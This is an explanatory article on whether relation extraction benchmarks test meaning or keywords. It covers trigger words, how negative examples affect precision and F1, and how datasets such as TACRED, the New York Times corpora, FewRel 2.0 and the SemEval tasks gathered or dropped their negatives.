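# Trigger words in negative examples: whether relation extraction benchmarks test meaning or keywords

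## What is a trigger word, and why do negative examples decide what a test measures?

Relation extraction is the task of finding pairs of things that, according to a text, stand in a given relation, such as who married whom, which company bought which, or which drug inhibits which protein. Programs that do this well can turn large collections of news articles or medical papers into tables of facts, and much of the demand comes from people who maintain such tables. *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025) traces more than three decades of this work and describes the usual output as triples of a subject, a relation and an object.

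Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are collections of texts that people have labeled with the right answers. A benchmark for relation extraction needs texts in which the relation is present and texts in which it is absent. What the score means depends largely on the texts in which the relation is absent. If hardly any of them contain the word "married", a program can score very well on marriages by looking for that word.

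### The task as a yes/no question

Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, break relation extraction down into yes/no decisions. Each input is a sentence, two entities marked in it (people, places, dates and so on) and one relation. The answer is 1 if the sentence expresses that relation between those two entities and 0 otherwise, regardless of facts from outside the text. One of their sentences reads, "Loomis is married to Hilary Mills, who wrote a biography about Norman Mailer." For the relation "spouse", the answer is 1 when Loomis and Hilary Mills are marked, but 0 when Loomis and Norman Mailer are marked in the same sentence.

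Most benchmarks cover several relations and combine the yes/no decisions into a single choice. The best-known example is TACRED, a dataset of about 106,000 sentences. Each item has a sentence, a marked subject, a marked object and one of 42 labels: 41 relations, plus "no relation" for pairs that fit none of them. *Re-TACRED* (2021), a revision of the dataset, illustrates the format with "John Doe lives in Miami", where John Doe is the subject and Miami the object. Crowd workers chose the labels. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) explains that they saw each sentence with the two names highlighted and picked either "no relation" or a relation from a list that fitted the types of the names. For a person and a city, for example, the list could include living there but not marriage.

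A negative example is an item whose correct answer is "no relation". In TACRED, 79.5% of the 106,264 items are negative examples, according to *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction* (2020). Some datasets have none. Ringwald and colleagues list 23 news datasets in a table and mark only seven as having negative examples.

With so many negatives, accuracy is a poor score. A program that answered "no relation" to every item in TACRED would be right 79.5% of the time without finding a single fact. Researchers therefore use precision and recall, which Ringwald and colleagues date to the Fourth Message Understanding Conference of 1992. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the actual positives that the system finds. In an example from Suchanek's *Evaluation*, the right answers are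 Homer, Bart, Lisa and Marge from *The Simpsons*, and the system returns Homer, Bart and Groening. Two of its three answers are right, so precision is 2/3. It found two of the four family members, so recall is 1/2.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The *Simpsons* system gets 4/7, or about 0.57. Written in counts, the same formula is

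F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP (true positives) is the number of correct yeses, FP (false positives) the number of wrong yeses and FN (false negatives) the number of wrong noes. There is no term for correct noes. Add a thousand sentences that a system correctly rejects and its F1 doesn't move. A negative example affects F1 only if the system gets it wrong, so what matters about the negatives is whether they are of a kind that the system might get wrong.

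### Trigger words

A trigger word is a word or phrase that commonly signals a relation, such as "married" for spouses or "because" for causes. In *Dialogue-Based Relation Extraction*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark triggers in transcripts of the television comedy *Friends*. For each related pair, the annotators marked the shortest unbroken stretch of text that most clearly indicates the relation. In one scene a character asks another about her brother, and "brother" is the trigger for the sibling relation.

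Of the related pairs, 49.6% had a trigger, but the share varied by relation, from zero for ages and 42.9% for places of residence to 86.7% for spouses and 100% for places of birth. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because two people can be related in many ways, so the speaker has to use a word that picks one out, whereas a person and a number can be related in fewer ways. If that is right, keyword rules are a much bigger problem for some relations than for others, and an average over forty relations can hide the difference.

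Triggers are useful evidence. *From What to Why* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the trigger and the types of the two entities are the most indicative information in an item. Its example is "Augustus is the youngest of five children of Hawkins." A reader who notices two people and the word "children" suspects a parent and a child, then reads the whole sentence to check.

System builders have long kept lists of words that suggest a relation. For spouses, the list in *Bootstrapping Relation Extractors using Syntactic Search by Examples* (2021) includes "husband", "widow", "bride", "wed" and also "divorced". Its list for founders of organisations includes "opened", "started" and "shaped", which also appear in many sentences that have nothing to do with founding. *Knowledge-based Extraction of Cause-Effect Relations from Biomedical Text* (2021) describes a list of 33 general causal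 triggers ("due to", "because") and 109 biomedical ones ("inhibits", "down-regulated"). *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses this method, collecting words that occur near annotated entity pairs and demoting or dropping those that go with several relations.

The annotators of the *Friends* transcripts marked a trigger only where the relation held, whereas a word on a trigger list can occur in any sentence, whether or not the relation holds. In the biomedical system, a listed word yields only a *candidate*, which later steps have to confirm. A system that learns from examples doesn't have those steps built in. It will learn to check the rest of the sentence only if doing so helps it classify the training examples correctly, and a test can measure whether it checks only if some of the test's negatives contain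 the trigger.

### How a sentence can contain the trigger and not the relation

Call such a negative trigger-bearing. There are four common ways for one to arise.

The trigger word may have another sense. "Since" can mean "because" or "from the time that". *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for the software that grades machine translations, includes a sentence about a building that has had no air quality test "since we were elected". The French original uses "depuis", which shows that "since" means "from the time that" here. A system that treats "since" as a causal trigger would wrongly extract the election as the cause of the missing test.

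Other negative examples deny the relation, or present it as a hypothesis, a doubt or a condition. "Sugar doesn't cause hyperactivity" contains "cause" and both the things asked about, in the right order. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (Hagen, Deckers and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, lists many ways to deny a cause. Some keep the trigger but put the negation far from it ("It is wrong that A causes B"), sometimes even in another sentence. Many other words weaken a claim without denying it; the lexicon in *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (2021) covers modality, propositional attitude and conditionality as well as negation.

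Hagen and colleagues also tested how a model trained on few denials handles them. They took a corpus of news sentences, rewrote about half of the causal ones by hand to deny the cause, and tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the result. The model misread 50 of the 105 denials in the validation set as causal claims when trained on the original corpus, but only 3 when trained on the rewritten one. Labelling errors may explain some of the original failure, since the researchers found mislabelled sentences in the old corpus, but the size of the drop suggests that the model could learn to tell denials from causal claims once its training data included more denials.

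Or the relation may hold between other entities. In the sentence about Loomis and Norman Mailer, someone is married, but the marriage isn't between those two. The word "married" has its ordinary sense, and the sentence plainly asserts the marriage. A system that checks only whether the sentence expresses a marriage will answer yes. Rosenman and colleagues call this check the event heuristic.

Finally, a text can mention the word or the topic without making any claim. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The cause of the rash is unknown." The sentence implies that the rash has a cause but doesn't name one, so there is no pair to extract. Quotation is another case. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and someone who repeats a false claim to rebut it is only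 mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that language models of the time got this distinction wrong in 14% to 37% of cases involving misinformation.

These cases can overlap. "He falsely said that A causes B" is both a denial and a mention, and is negative either way. More importantly, some sentences are negative only under particular annotation instructions. Anuyah and colleagues told their annotators to treat "Scientists believe X causes Y" as non-causal because it reports a belief rather than stating a fact. A benchmark that collects scientists' beliefs would need the opposite label. Conventions differ even for denials. Hagen and colleagues point to a corpus of political texts whose annotators were instructed to mark "The policy did not improve the situation" as causal. So a system can fail on a negative example that contains a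 trigger word because it ignored the context, or because it read the context correctly but followed a different convention.

### One rule and three tests

Negatives differ in difficulty even when nobody designed them to. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) examined a sample of 40 negatives, 14 of which contained a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong date for a question that asked for a date. The system failed on 2 of those 14 and on 1 of the other 26. These counts are far too small to be reliable, but a simple calculation can show how much the mix of negatives might matter.

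Suppose a test for the spouse relation has 100 positives and 900 negatives. Of the positives, 90 contain the word "married" and the other ten express the relation in other words. That 90% is close to the share of spouse pairs with a trigger in the *Friends* transcripts. A crude system could answer yes whenever a sentence contains "married", regardless of which two people are marked.

If 2% of the negatives (18 sentences) happen to contain "married", the rule labels 108 sentences positive, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90/108, or 0.83, its recall is 90/100, and its F1 is 180/(180 + 18 + 10), about 0.87. Suppose we now replace some of the negatives with negatives that contain the trigger word and change nothing else.

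| Negatives containing "married" | Wrong yeses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 450 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 900 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The rule and the positive examples are the same in every row. In the last row, the rule scores slightly below the 0.18 that a program would get by answering yes to everything. Someone who saw only the 0.87 might reasonably conclude that the system had learned to recognise marriages.

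Trained models show a milder version of the same effect. When Rosenman and colleagues added hard negatives to the TACRED test set, the precision of a model built on SpanBERT fell from 70.8% to 43.3%, while its recall stayed at 70.9%. Part of that fall is due to the selection method, because they had used a SpanBERT model to find suspicious sentences. But the precision of three other models, which were not used in the selection, also fell to between 42% and 44%.

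The meaning of a score on such a benchmark therefore depends on how many of the negatives contain the trigger. If hardly any do, a keyword rule may explain most of the score.

If the answer is "all of them", the test still needs to be checked for other surface tokens that separate the two classes. Sentences with some triggers may be positive much more often than sentences with others, or the negatives may share a word that the positives lack. Suppose all 900 negatives in the last row are denials containing the word "not", and none of the positives contain it. The rule "married, and no 'not'" then accepts 90 positives and no negatives. Its F1 is 0.95, higher than the keyword rule's score on the easy test, even though it doesn't check who is supposed to be married to whom.

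## What do scores hide when negatives are missing or easy?

The spouse test in the previous section had 900 negatives, nearly all of them easy in its first version. Some widely used benchmarks have had no negatives, because researchers removed the sentences without a relation when they prepared the data. Extraction systems reached F1 scores above 90% on one of these benchmarks, which made the task look nearly solved.

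### Ninety percent on sentences that all state a fact

The benchmark's sentences come from *New York Times* articles, and programs labelled them using distant supervision. The programs looked up known facts in a database and gave a sentence the label of a fact whenever it mentioned both of the fact's entities. This avoids labelling by hand, but some labels are wrong. *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (Sabo, Elazar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence about Barack Obama visiting Hawaii, which would get the label "born in".

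Most of the sentences matched no known fact. Researchers kept these sentences, labelled "none", when their systems were given a pair of entities and had to choose a relation for it. But from 2018 onwards, researchers whose systems had to find both the entities and the relations dropped these sentences, and later papers reused the smaller datasets. A system that treated every sentence as having something to extract would lose no points for it on these datasets.

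Saini, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *90% F1 Score in Relational Triple Extraction*, put the missing sentences back and tested nine systems, using two versions of the corpus, NYT24 and NYT29. The NYT24 test set grew from 5,000 sentences to 9,969, about half of which contained no relation. The table shows F1 on NYT24.

| System | Original test | Empty sentences added to the test | Added to the training data too | Two-step remedy |
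|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneRel | 0.922 | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.834 |
| BiRTE | 0.917 | 0.747 | 0.820 | 0.829 |
| TDEER | 0.915 | 0.754 | 0.748 | 0.830 |
| PRGC | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.784 | 0.816 |
| GRTE | 0.926 | 0.760 | 0.796 | 0.839 |
| PtrNet | 0.896 | 0.671 | 0.761 | 0.811 |
| CasRel | 0.892 | 0.725 | 0.742 | 0.810 |
| TPLinker | 0.915 | 0.756 | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| PFN | 0.905 | 0.694 | 0.766 | 0.818 |

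Adding the empty sentences only to the test set lowered the systems' scores by 14 to 23 points. The whole loss is in precision, because the new sentences contain no triples to find and so can't affect recall. The published scores imply that GRTE, the best system on the original test, extracted about 0.7 false triples per empty sentence, and that PtrNet extracted more than one.

This is partly unfair, because the systems' training data contained no empty sentences. When Saini and colleagues added such sentences to the training data, GRTE's false triples fell to about 0.16 per empty sentence, but its recall also fell, from 0.924 to 0.769. After retraining, each system scored 10 to 17 points below its original score on NYT24 and 6 to 15 points below it on NYT29, where the original scores were only about 0.75.

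The two-step remedy first uses a separate classifier to decide whether a sentence contains any relation. Only the sentences it accepts go to the extraction system, which doesn't need sentences without relations in its own training data. This beat retraining for all nine systems on NYT24, but on NYT29 it helped five and slightly hurt four.

The remedy's classifier is not given the entities that the relation is supposed to connect. Saini and colleagues expected it to work because most sentences with a relation contain "clue tokens", their term for trigger words, as in their example calling Paul Allen "a co-founder of Microsoft". The yes/no version of the classifier reached an F1 of 0.877 on NYT24, where giving every sentence the same label would score about 0.67. The researchers didn't check which words the classifier relied on, but if their explanation is right, the remedy is largely a trained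 trigger detector, and it works because most of the restored negatives are easy. It would not filter out the sentence about Loomis and Norman Mailer, because that sentence does mention a marriage.

Some of the restored negatives may be positives. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, note that under distant supervision a missing label only means that the database has no information about the pair. A sentence can state a marriage that the database lacks, and a system that finds it is then charged with a false positive. Nobody has measured how much of the drop on the *New York Times* data comes from these mislabeled sentences.

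*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same pattern. When the researchers added unrelated pairs, a language model's precision on scientific texts fell from 38.5% to 16.2%, while recall stayed about the same. Researchers have also continued to remove negatives. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Continual Few-Shot Relation Extractors* (2024) describes filtering "no relation" out of TACRED before dividing up the other 41 labels.

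### More negatives or harder negatives?

A falling score doesn't by itself show that the new negatives are hard. The "married" rule had an F1 of 0.87 on 100 positives and 900 negatives, 18 of which contained the word. If someone collected ten times as many negatives from the same source, 180 of the 9,000 would contain "married", so precision would drop from 0.83 to 0.33 and F1 to 0.49. Precision and F1 would fall to the same values if the total stayed at 900 and hard negatives replaced easy ones until 180 contained "married".

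Precision, recall and F1 are identical in the two cases, although in one of them the negatives are no harder than before. What differs is the false positive rate, the share of negatives that the system wrongly accepts. It is still 2% on the bigger test, and 20% on the harder one. As *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains, recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how common the positives are, but precision does. If r is the number of positives per negative, then

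precision = (recall × r) / (recall × r + false positive rate)

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses this dependence to predict how a system's precision will change on a test with a different r. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) uses it to make tests comparable by choosing a reference share of positives and weighting the wrong yeses as if each test had that share. With a reference of 10%, the 180 wrong yeses on the bigger test count as 18, and precision returns to 0.83. The harder test already has 10% positives, so its precision stays at 0.33.

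The lower raw score on the bigger test is still correct. Running the rule over an archive with that mix of sentences would produce two false marriages for every true one. But the lower score isn't evidence that the bigger test contains a kind of sentence the rule can't handle.

By this standard, the *New York Times* experiment provides little evidence about how hard the negatives are. The original test had no empty sentences, so there is no earlier false positive rate to compare with. The drop shows the effect of including any negatives at all.

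### "None of the above"

In few-shot relation classification, a system receives a few example sentences for each of several new relations, often one example for each of five, and must choose which of those relations another sentence expresses. The task simulates the situation of a user who wants to extract a new relation but doesn't have thousands of labelled examples.

The standard dataset, FewRel, has 100 relations with 700 Wikipedia sentences each. In the original 2018 version, the sentence to classify always expressed one of the five candidate relations, so systems never had to detect when none of them was present. The best system reached 93.9% accuracy, above the human score of 92.2%.

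*FewRel 2.0* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) added the option "none of the above". One of its illustrations offers two relations, date of birth and place of birth, for a sentence about Shakespeare dying at 52. When half of the sentences fit none of the offered relations, a model called BERT-PAIR got all of those wrong if it ignored the new option, so its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 44.0%. A version that could choose "none of the above" scored 80.3%.

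The Shakespeare sentence still expresses a relation, though, as does every other "none of the above" sentence in FewRel 2.0, because Gao and colleagues drew them all from the dataset's other relations. Sabo and colleagues called this highly unrealistic, arguing that in ordinary text most pairs of entities have none of the wanted relations, and many have no definite relation at all. Some negatives will also be sentences that do contain a wanted relation, but between other entities, a case FewRel 2.0 does not cover.

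So they derived a new test from TACRED, whose annotators had also labelled unrelated pairs. They reserved 10 of its 41 relations for testing, relabelled the rest as "none of the above", and drew the sentences to classify at random from the resulting data. When a model chooses among five relations at a time, 97.5% of the correct answers are "none of the above", so they scored the ten relations by F1 rather than accuracy.

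With one example per relation, the paper's best model, MNAV, had an F1 of 75.2 on FewRel 2.0 and 12.4 on few-shot TACRED, while BERT-PAIR had 71.9 and 10.2. With five examples, MNAV's scores were 80.1 and 30.0.

Having more negatives of the same kind explains at least half of this collapse. Sabo and colleagues kept FewRel 2.0's own sentences and only raised the share of "none of the above" from 50% to 97.5%, in training and testing. This closed 33 points of the 63-point gap between the two datasets with one example, and 35 points of the 50-point gap with five. A smaller training set explained another 5 points with one example and 1.5 with five. Harder negatives plausibly explain part of the remainder, but no experiment held the balance fixed and changed only the negatives, and the datasets also differ in other ways, such as how often the entities are pronouns.

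The hard negatives seem to have been those whose entity types matched an example's. Sabo and colleagues read 50 cases in which the model had wrongly chosen a relation. In every one, the sentence had the same entity types, such as a person and a place, in the same order as the example it was matched with. The model had apparently learned to do little more than compare types. Alam and colleagues later tried a rule that only compares types. It picks a relation whose example has the same entity types, and otherwise answers "none of the above". On few-shot TACRED with one example, the rule's F1 was 10.7, and MNAV's in the same comparison was 10.9.

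### Later results

Alam and colleagues also applied the procedure to NYT29 and to a Wikipedia dataset labelled from the Wikidata database. With one example per relation, the best F1 was 24.8 on TACRED, 29.0 on NYT29 and 9.7 on the Wikipedia data, and no method scored highest on all three. Low scores are therefore not unique to TACRED, but they don't all have the same cause. Alam and colleagues attributed the very low Wikipedia scores mainly to rare entities. NYT29 has no negatives of its own, so its "none of the above" sentences all carry the label of some other relation, which is what Sabo and colleagues had objected to in FewRel 2.0.

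Newer models do better on few-shot TACRED, though still not well. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) reports a score of 39.4 with Qwen3-14B, reached by adding automatically collected examples to the single given one. Qwen3-14B is small by current standards, so larger models may score higher. The method first checks entity types, and this check alone discards 86% of the candidate relations. A system that can tell a person from a company can therefore easily reject most of the test's many negatives.

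Those that survive such a check can be hard for a different reason. *The Answer Lies Within* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a best F1 of 37.3 on a sample of the same test and describes a model that had to decide whether two sentences express the same relation. One says that a man called Gadahn "is also known as" Azzam al-Amriki, and the other says that Arcandor "was known as" Karstadt in 2000. The model answered yes, which was wrong because the relation concerns the names of people and Arcandor was a company. Type information could have settled this case, but the model went by the shared phrase "known as".

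### Questions that the sentence doesn't answer

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* produces negatives without needing annotators to mark unrelated pairs. It turns each relation into a question, such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?", and a system must find the answer in a sentence or report that there is none. For a negative, the researchers took a sentence that expresses a different relation about the same person, such as Merkel being Chancellor of Germany, and checked that it didn't contain the right answer. This gave them more than two million negatives. They trained and tested with one negative per positive, a much lower proportion of negatives than in few-shot TACRED.

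Of the 40 sampled negatives, 14 contained a wrong answer of the right type. One pairs a question about who John McCain is married to with the sentence "John McCain chose Sarah Palin as his running mate". Palin is a person, so a system has to distinguish a running mate from a spouse. The other 26 had no such candidate. The sentence about Merkel's office names no other person, so a system can reject it without any information about marriage, just by checking for a person to answer "who".

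The same skill also helped with the positives. In a sample of 60, the researchers judged that the main clue was the type of the answer in 58% and the wording of the relation in 42%. For instance, the word "tenor" in a sentence is enough to answer a question about an opera singer's voice type.

Even the McCain sentence is hard only for a system that relies on entity types. It doesn't contain "married", "wife" or any other usual trigger for the spouse relation, so a keyword rule would reject it. The method tends to produce such sentences because it picks ones that state a different relation, which usually involves different words.

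## How have benchmarks collected negatives that contain the trigger?

To get negatives that contain the trigger, unlike the sentence about McCain and Palin, a benchmark builder has to collect sentences with that trigger and find out which ones don't express the relation.

### Search first, label afterwards

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write a list of trigger words, or of patterns with gaps, such as "* leads to *".
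2. Search a collection of texts, or the web, for matches.
3. Have people read each match and decide whether it expresses the relation.
4. Keep the accepted matches as positives and the rejected ones as negatives.

The 2016 survey *Automatic Extraction of Causal Relations from Natural Language Texts* gives "smoking leads to cancer" and "paths lead to the garden" as two uses of "lead to". A search for the phrase finds both, and an annotator labels the first as causal and the second as negative.

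The survey also describes an early dataset of this kind, which Roxana Girju built in 2003. Girju started from 60 verbs that can express causation and found 6,523 places where one of them stood between two noun phrases. Of these, 2,101 were causal, and the other 4,422 became the negatives. Later datasets use variants of the same idea for counterfactual statements, events (MAVEN) and biomedical causal claims (PubMedCausal).

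Builders work this way mainly because most relations are rare. Blanco, Castell and Moldovan (2008) classified 1,270 sentences by hand for *Causal Relation Extraction* and found 170 causal relations, or about one for every seven sentences. Causation is a common relation, though. If only one sentence in a thousand expresses a relation, annotators have to read about 70,000 random sentences to find 70 positives, and nearly all the negatives they collect will be easy. With a search pattern that is right half the time, they need to read only 140 sentences, and the 70 they reject all match the pattern.

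A search for listed triggers finds only sentences that contain one of them. "Be careful. It's unstable" gives a reason without any connective, so a search for "because" and its synonyms will miss it. Blanco and colleagues first found causal relations by reading, and the one sentence structure they went on to study covered 64% of them. Recall on a dataset built by trigger search measures only the share of positives with a listed trigger that a system finds, and the system may do much worse on positives without one.

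A longer list of triggers covers more positives, but it can also add many useless negatives. In *What causes a causal relation?*, Mihăilă and Ananiadou took every phrase that annotators had marked as a causal trigger in 19 biomedical articles, then counted every occurrence of those phrases as causal. This necessarily found all the marked triggers, but its precision was only 8.4%. The word "and", for example, was causal once and not causal 2,305 times. Keeping "and" on a dataset's list would add all 2,305 negatives, but a system could reject them by ignoring the word and would miss only one positive. So a negative can contain a trigger and still be easy. "Resulting in", with 6 causal uses and 14 others, would be a much better source of hard negatives.

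### SemEval-2007: a separate test for each relation

SemEval is a series of competitions in which organisers publish a dataset and research teams submit systems. *SemEval-2007 Task 04* (Girju, Nakov and colleagues, 2007) had a separate yes/no test for each of seven relations between common nouns: Part-Whole (a door and its car), Content-Container (apples and a basket), Product-Producer (honey and a bee), Cause-Effect (laughing and wrinkles), Instrument-Agency (a laser and a printer), Origin-Entity (outer space and a message from it) and Theme-Tool (news and a conference).

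For each relation, one organiser collected sentences with Google queries in which an asterisk stands for any word. The queries for Content-Container included "* contains *", "* holds *" and "the * in the *". The organisers used several patterns per relation for variety and aimed for about as many negatives as positives. Two other people then labelled each sentence independently. They agreed 70.3% of the time, discussed every disagreement, revised the definitions to cover the disputed cases, and discarded any sentence on which they still differed. This left 140 training sentences and between 71 and 93 test sentences per relation. The share of positives in the test set ranged from 36% (Part-Whole) to 67% (Product-Producer).

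The organisers called their negatives near misses. They expected that searching for positives and negatives with the same patterns would produce them. They also believed that near misses would be more useful for training than random negatives, but did not test this. One near miss for Part-Whole says that some wings "are from a trashed plane". The label is negative because the wings are no longer part of the plane, so the sentence is about where they came from.

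These negatives contain trigger words only in a loose sense. The word "contains" is a fairly good sign that one thing is inside another, but the pattern "the * in the *" also matches a huge number of sentences about other things.

Fourteen teams took part. Some systems also used information the organisers had added by hand, namely the meaning of each noun in WordNet (a database that arranges words by meaning) or the query that had found the sentence. The table compares the best scores with those of two trivial strategies, all averaged over the seven relations.

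| Strategy or system | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes to everything | 48.5% | 0.648 |
| Give the more common answer for each relation | 57.0% | 0.308 |
| Best system without noun meanings or queries | 66.0% | 0.648 |
| Best system with queries only | 67.0% | 0.651 |
| Best system with noun meanings only | 76.3% | 0.724 |

Without the hand-labelled noun meanings, the best systems had practically the same F1 as a program that always says yes, though their accuracy shows that they had learned a little. F1 can make a weak system look good when half the items are positive, and it can make the relations hard to compare. The best F1 on any relation was 0.837, for Product-Producer, but always saying yes gives 0.800 there. The best score on Part-Whole was lower, at 0.764, but far more impressive, because always saying yes gives 0.531.

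Nakov and Hearst (2007), in *UCB*, report accuracies for a version of their system that used only the words of the sentence. These average about 59%, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. With 549 test sentences in all, a gap that small could easily be chance. The result suggests that a system would have struggled to pass these tests just by looking for particular words, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Nakov and Hearst had first removed very common words, probably including prepositions such as "in" and "from", and their system classified each sentence by finding its closest match among only 140 training examples.

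If some queries had returned mostly positives and others mostly negatives, a system given the query could have exploited the difference. Across 12 comparisons from three teams, providing the query raised F1 by an average of 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). But most of a query's words appear in the sentence, so a system might have learned any such pattern without being given the query.

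### Near misses in the nouns and near misses in the words between them

Much of the early work on these relations relied on the two nouns. A branch is usually part of a tree, so a system with a good enough dictionary can guess Part-Whole without reading the sentence. *Identifying Semantic Relations in Context* (Rozovskaya and Girju, 2009) tested whether this works for near misses. Its examples use the same two nouns in three different relations: someone grabs the branches of a tree (Part-Whole), burns branches cut from a tree (Origin-Entity), and assembles plastic branches for an artificial tree (Purpose).

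They built a corpus of 1,000 sentences, partly from the 2007 data, and compared a system that used only the meanings of the nouns with two that also used the context.

| Relation | Nouns only | Context words and grammar | Nouns and some context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component of a whole | 61.2 | 87 | 86.3 |
| Origin | 57.3 | 77 | 78.0 |
| Purpose | 59.1 | 87 | 88.7 |

Rozovskaya and Girju concluded that a system has to go beyond the nouns and rely heavily on context. That seems right, but the context that helped consisted of features such as verbs and the prepositions "from" and "for", so the systems seem to have separated these near misses partly by their trigger words. The sentences were hard for a system that relied on nouns, but a preposition lookup might have classified many of them correctly. A keyword rule does poorly on the opposite kind of near miss, where the connecting words are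 the same but the relation differs.

One of their errors is of that kind. "A cup of that soup" refers to a portion of soup that already exists, while "a cup of soup" only gives an amount, so the word "that" is a useful clue. The system relied on this clue when it misclassified an offer to pour "a cup of that apricot tea you like", where "that" refers to a kind of tea, not a particular pot.

### SemEval-2010: one test for nine relations

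*SemEval-2010 Task 8* (Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues) replaced the separate tests with a single one. A system now had to choose among nine relations and "Other", and also identify which noun played which role. The new dataset had 10,717 sentences, up from 1,529 in the old one.

In their plan for the task, Hendrickx and colleagues had called the separate yes/no tests an important limitation. They argued that in practice any relation can hold between two nouns in a text, and the system isn't told in advance which one to check for. "Other" was meant to represent all relations outside the nine. To do well, a system would have to find the boundary between each relation and everything else, which they hoped would help it generalise to larger and messier data.

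The 2010 format changed how near misses are labeled. Suppose a search for Content-Container finds a sentence containing "the apples were quickly put in the basket". In the 2007 format, it would be a negative because it describes a movement and not a location, and a system would only have to reject Content-Container. In the 2010 format, it is a positive example of Entity-Destination, and the system has to identify that relation. If "already" replaces "quickly", the sentence counts as Content-Container. A rejected sentence goes into "Other" only if it fits none of the nine relations.

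The new format is more demanding in one way, because a system has to tell similar relations apart, but it contains far fewer true negatives. "Other" makes up 17.4% of the sentences, whereas about half of the 2007 data was negative. The official score averages F1 over the nine relations and leaves out the F1 for "Other", which was often below 0.40. A system still loses points if it labels an "Other" sentence as one of the nine relations.

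The organisers also collected the sentences differently. They gathered around 1,200 per relation, using between one hundred and several hundred search patterns for each, and aimed for roughly 90% positives. The actual average was about 75%, because the patterns returned more near misses than planned. But for Cause-Effect it was 91.2%, which leaves only about 100 near misses. The 2007 data had about as many near misses for Cause-Effect, but only about a tenth as many positives (some 114).

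Cause-Effect was also the easiest relation in the competition. The winning system reached an F1 of 0.896 on it, compared with 0.685 on Instrument-Agency, where 60.8% of the retrieved sentences were positive. The share of near misses doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Content-Container had an even lower share of positives (59.3%) and wasn't among the two hardest relations. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest that the hard relations may have had more varied sentences.

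That variety depended on the search queries. Collecting 1,200 examples "in realistic time" required queries that returned many hits, and many of those for Content-Container used obvious containers such as boxes and suitcases. A system could classify some examples correctly by learning that a suitcase usually contains something. Even with such queries, the whole exercise took more than 1,000 person-hours.

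Over all nine relations, a simple classifier that used only words from the sentence scored 0.575, and the best system scored 0.822. All the systems got the same 152 test sentences wrong. In one of them, a bottle carrier "converts your bottle into a canteen". The correct label is "Other", but systems labeled it Entity-Destination because of "into", or Content-Container because of the nouns. In another, towboats use rudders. The rudder is part of the boat, but systems labeled the relation Instrument-Agency, probably because of the verb "use".

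This dataset probably lacks a common kind of negative, sentences that contain a trigger but deny the relation. Its guidelines disallowed annotation inside a negation or after a modal verb such as "may", so a good score is weak evidence that a system can recognise a denial.

### Connectives with more than one use

Short connecting words such as "since" and "after" are a convenient source of hard negatives because they are common and have several uses. A benchmark builder can find every occurrence in a fixed collection of texts and label them all. The share of positives for each word then reflects how people use it in those texts, whereas in a web search it also depends on the choice of queries.

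Blanco and colleagues searched a corpus for places where "because", "since", "after" or "as" joined a verb phrase to a clause. They found 1,068, of which 517 were causal. The other 551 are negatives that all contain a word that can signal a cause. One example is "The executions took place a few hours after they announced their conviction."

| Word | Share of its uses that are causal | Share of all causal examples |
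|---|---|---|
| because | 98.43% | 73.39% |
| since | 49.61% | 12.52% |
| after | 15.35% | 6.85% |
| as | 11.21% | 7.34% |

They trained decision trees on the connective, the words modifying it, and the tense and meaning of the two verbs, among other features. For the causal class, precision was 0.955, recall 0.842 and F1 0.895. But in their error analysis, they found that the model could handle only "because" and "since", and missed all the causal uses of "after" and "as". This had little effect on its scores, since only about one causal example in seven uses either of those words.

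Blanco and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "They arrested him after he assaulted them", which is causal, and "He left after she had left", which is not. Such pairs may differ only in the features for the verbs' meanings. Replacing "after" with "because" doesn't tell them apart, since "He left because she had left" is also a good sentence.

Their result for "since" is more encouraging than the overall score. About half of its uses are causal, so the word alone gives almost no help. A program that accepted every "since" would have an F1 of 0.66, while the model reached 0.898. There were only about 130 sentences with "since", but the model must have used something besides the connective. It may have used verb tense, because "since" usually goes with a perfect tense when it refers to time, as in "had laughed since the morning began".

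Bethard and colleagues (2008) took this further by using a single connective. They collected 1,000 pairs of events joined by "and", and had annotators decide whether a phrase like "and as a result" fitted the meaning. The annotators agreed on 77.8% of the causal labels. A rule based only on the connective can't separate causal pairs from the others, because the connective is the same in every pair. Trained models beat the baselines, but Bethard and colleagues thought simple grammatical cues might not be enough for the harder cases.

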